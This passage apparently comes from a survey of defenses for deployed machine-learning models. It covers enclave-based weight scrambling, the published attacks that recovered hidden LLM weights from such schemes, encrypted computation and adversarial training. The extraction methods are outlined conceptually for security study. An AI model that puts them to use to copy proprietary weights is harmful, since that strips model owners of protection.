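Keeping the model on a server is the simplest of these measures. It leaves an attacker with only black-box access and lets the owner limit queries and watch for suspicious ones, which is hard to enforce on someone else's phone. An attacker can still train a surrogate on the answers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites work that reproduced performance similar to GPT-3.5's with few resources. Users also need a connection and have to send their data to the server,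 and developers often put a model on the device to avoid these requirements.

Trusted hardware reserves a protected area of a processor, called an enclave, whose contents even the operating system can't read. According to *Phantom* (Bai, Chowdhuryy and colleagues, 2025), Intel's early version gave programs less than 128 megabytes of usable protected memory, while its newer server version allows up to 512 gigabytes. Phones have much less, and an enclave usually can't use the device's graphics processor (GPU) without exposing the data to it. Some recent server GPUs have their own protection, but few devices have these GPUs.

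### Scrambled weights outside the enclave

Many designs therefore scramble the weights, let the GPU do the large multiplications, and correct the results inside the enclave. To protect a table of weights W, the enclave could add a table of random numbers R. For an input X, the GPU would return X(W + R) = XW + XR, and the enclave would subtract XR. This hides W well, but calculating XR takes as much work as calculating XW, so using the GPU saves the enclave no work. Practical schemes instead change the weights in a pattern that takes little computation to undo, and attackers try to find that pattern.

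*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) describes an attack on designs that save time by making all their noise from combinations of a small, fixed set of secret vectors. An attacker who watches enough calculations can work out which directions the noise can take and remove it. The researchers recovered the secrets of one layer of LLaMA-3 8B in about six minutes.

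Another scheme, ArrowCloak, came from researchers who had just broken five earlier ones. It adds multiples of one secret vector to every column of weights, then shuffles the columns. In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) recovered the vector from what the columns had in common, then matched the columns to those of the public model the owner had started from. Their rebuilt classifiers agreed with the originals on 94.4% to 99.5% of inputs, and the attack needed no queries or training data. Using 512 secret vectors reduced the agreement to 48% in one test, but it also increased the enclave's workload.

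Some schemes directly apply the defenders' argument about fast-changing secrets by changing their secrets every few rounds, but each change also shows the attacker the same weights hidden in a different way. Suppose a scheme hides the weights (2, 1, 3) by adding a secret number to one of them. The attacker sees (7, 1, 3) under one key and (2, 9, 3) under the next. An attacker who works out which weight each key altered can combine the two views to get all three weights.

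Collapse, the attack by Zhou and colleagues described earlier, applies a similar idea to large tables. It removes a changing mask by comparing four views and finding the few directions that the masks affect. The researchers tested it on five published schemes, including ArrowCloak. The copied models averaged 90% to 91% accuracy against each scheme, compared with 91.1% with full access to the weights and 62.5% without them. The attack assumes the attacker can identify the public model the owner started from.

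*Amulet* (2025) presents a proof that its scrambled weights reveal nothing about the originals. A proof is better evidence than a list of failed attacks, but ArrowCloak also came with a mathematical security argument, and Liu and colleagues showed that the argument did not establish what ArrowCloak's inventors claimed. A developer should probably wait to rely on *Amulet* until other researchers have tried to break it.

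### Encrypted computation and cryptographic obfuscation

Encrypted computation doesn't require trusting the hardware. Homomorphic encryption lets a machine calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. Secure multi-party computation divides the secrets between several machines. For example, the owner can split a weight of 7 into −12 and 19 and give one part to each of two servers. For an input x, the servers compute −12x and 19x, which add up to 7x. In a real system the parts are random, so neither part alone reveals the weight.

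Both methods offer strong guarantees, but Bai and colleagues consider them too slow for real-time use or small devices. Saini and colleagues write that homomorphic encryption is often too slow for language models.

Cryptographic program obfuscation would suit a phone better in principle, since the user could hold the whole program and run it without an enclave or a second machine. But no practical version exists for a large neural network, and adversarial examples would still work against a model even if it were perfectly obfuscated.

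### Adversarial training

Adversarial training hides nothing. It instead tries to remove the weakness that an attacker exploits, by choosing weights θ that minimise the average of

max L(θ, x + δ, y), over all changes δ of at most ε per feature

The developer approximates the maximum with an attack such as PGD. With ten PGD steps per update, training takes about 11 times as many passes through the network as standard training.

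Adversarial training still protects a model when the attacker can read everything. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept 47.2% accuracy under Gupta and Ajanthan's white-box attack. Obfuscation would have to be very good to protect a model as well, and all of that protection could be lost if someone reversed it.

However, 47.2% is a poor result. If an attack fails on half of all pictures and the attacker can choose among ten unrelated ones, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. Adversarial training also protects best against the kinds of change used in training. For example, the adversarially trained malware detector in the HashTran-DNN experiments did worse when the attacker could add any number of features. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy somewhat on unaltered inputs, and it doesn't stop anyone from copying the model.

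### Combining layers

These measures cover different weaknesses, so a developer can benefit from combining them. A server can limit how many inputs an attacker tries, and adversarial training makes each attempt less likely to work. On a device, obfuscation that takes little effort to add can deter attackers who only run existing tools.

Multiplying the rates at which attacks get past each layer would probably overstate the layers' combined protection. If a disguise stops 90 of 100 attackers and adversarial training stops half of all attacks, multiplying gives five successful attackers. However, the ten who get past the disguise are likely to be the most skilled and persistent, and they can keep trying different inputs, so most or all of them may succeed.

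The developer should give testers the undisguised model, with its weights and gradients, and use those results to decide whether it is safe to ship. Testing only the disguised version would mostly measure how well the testers can reverse-engineer it, and a new tool could make that result obsolete.
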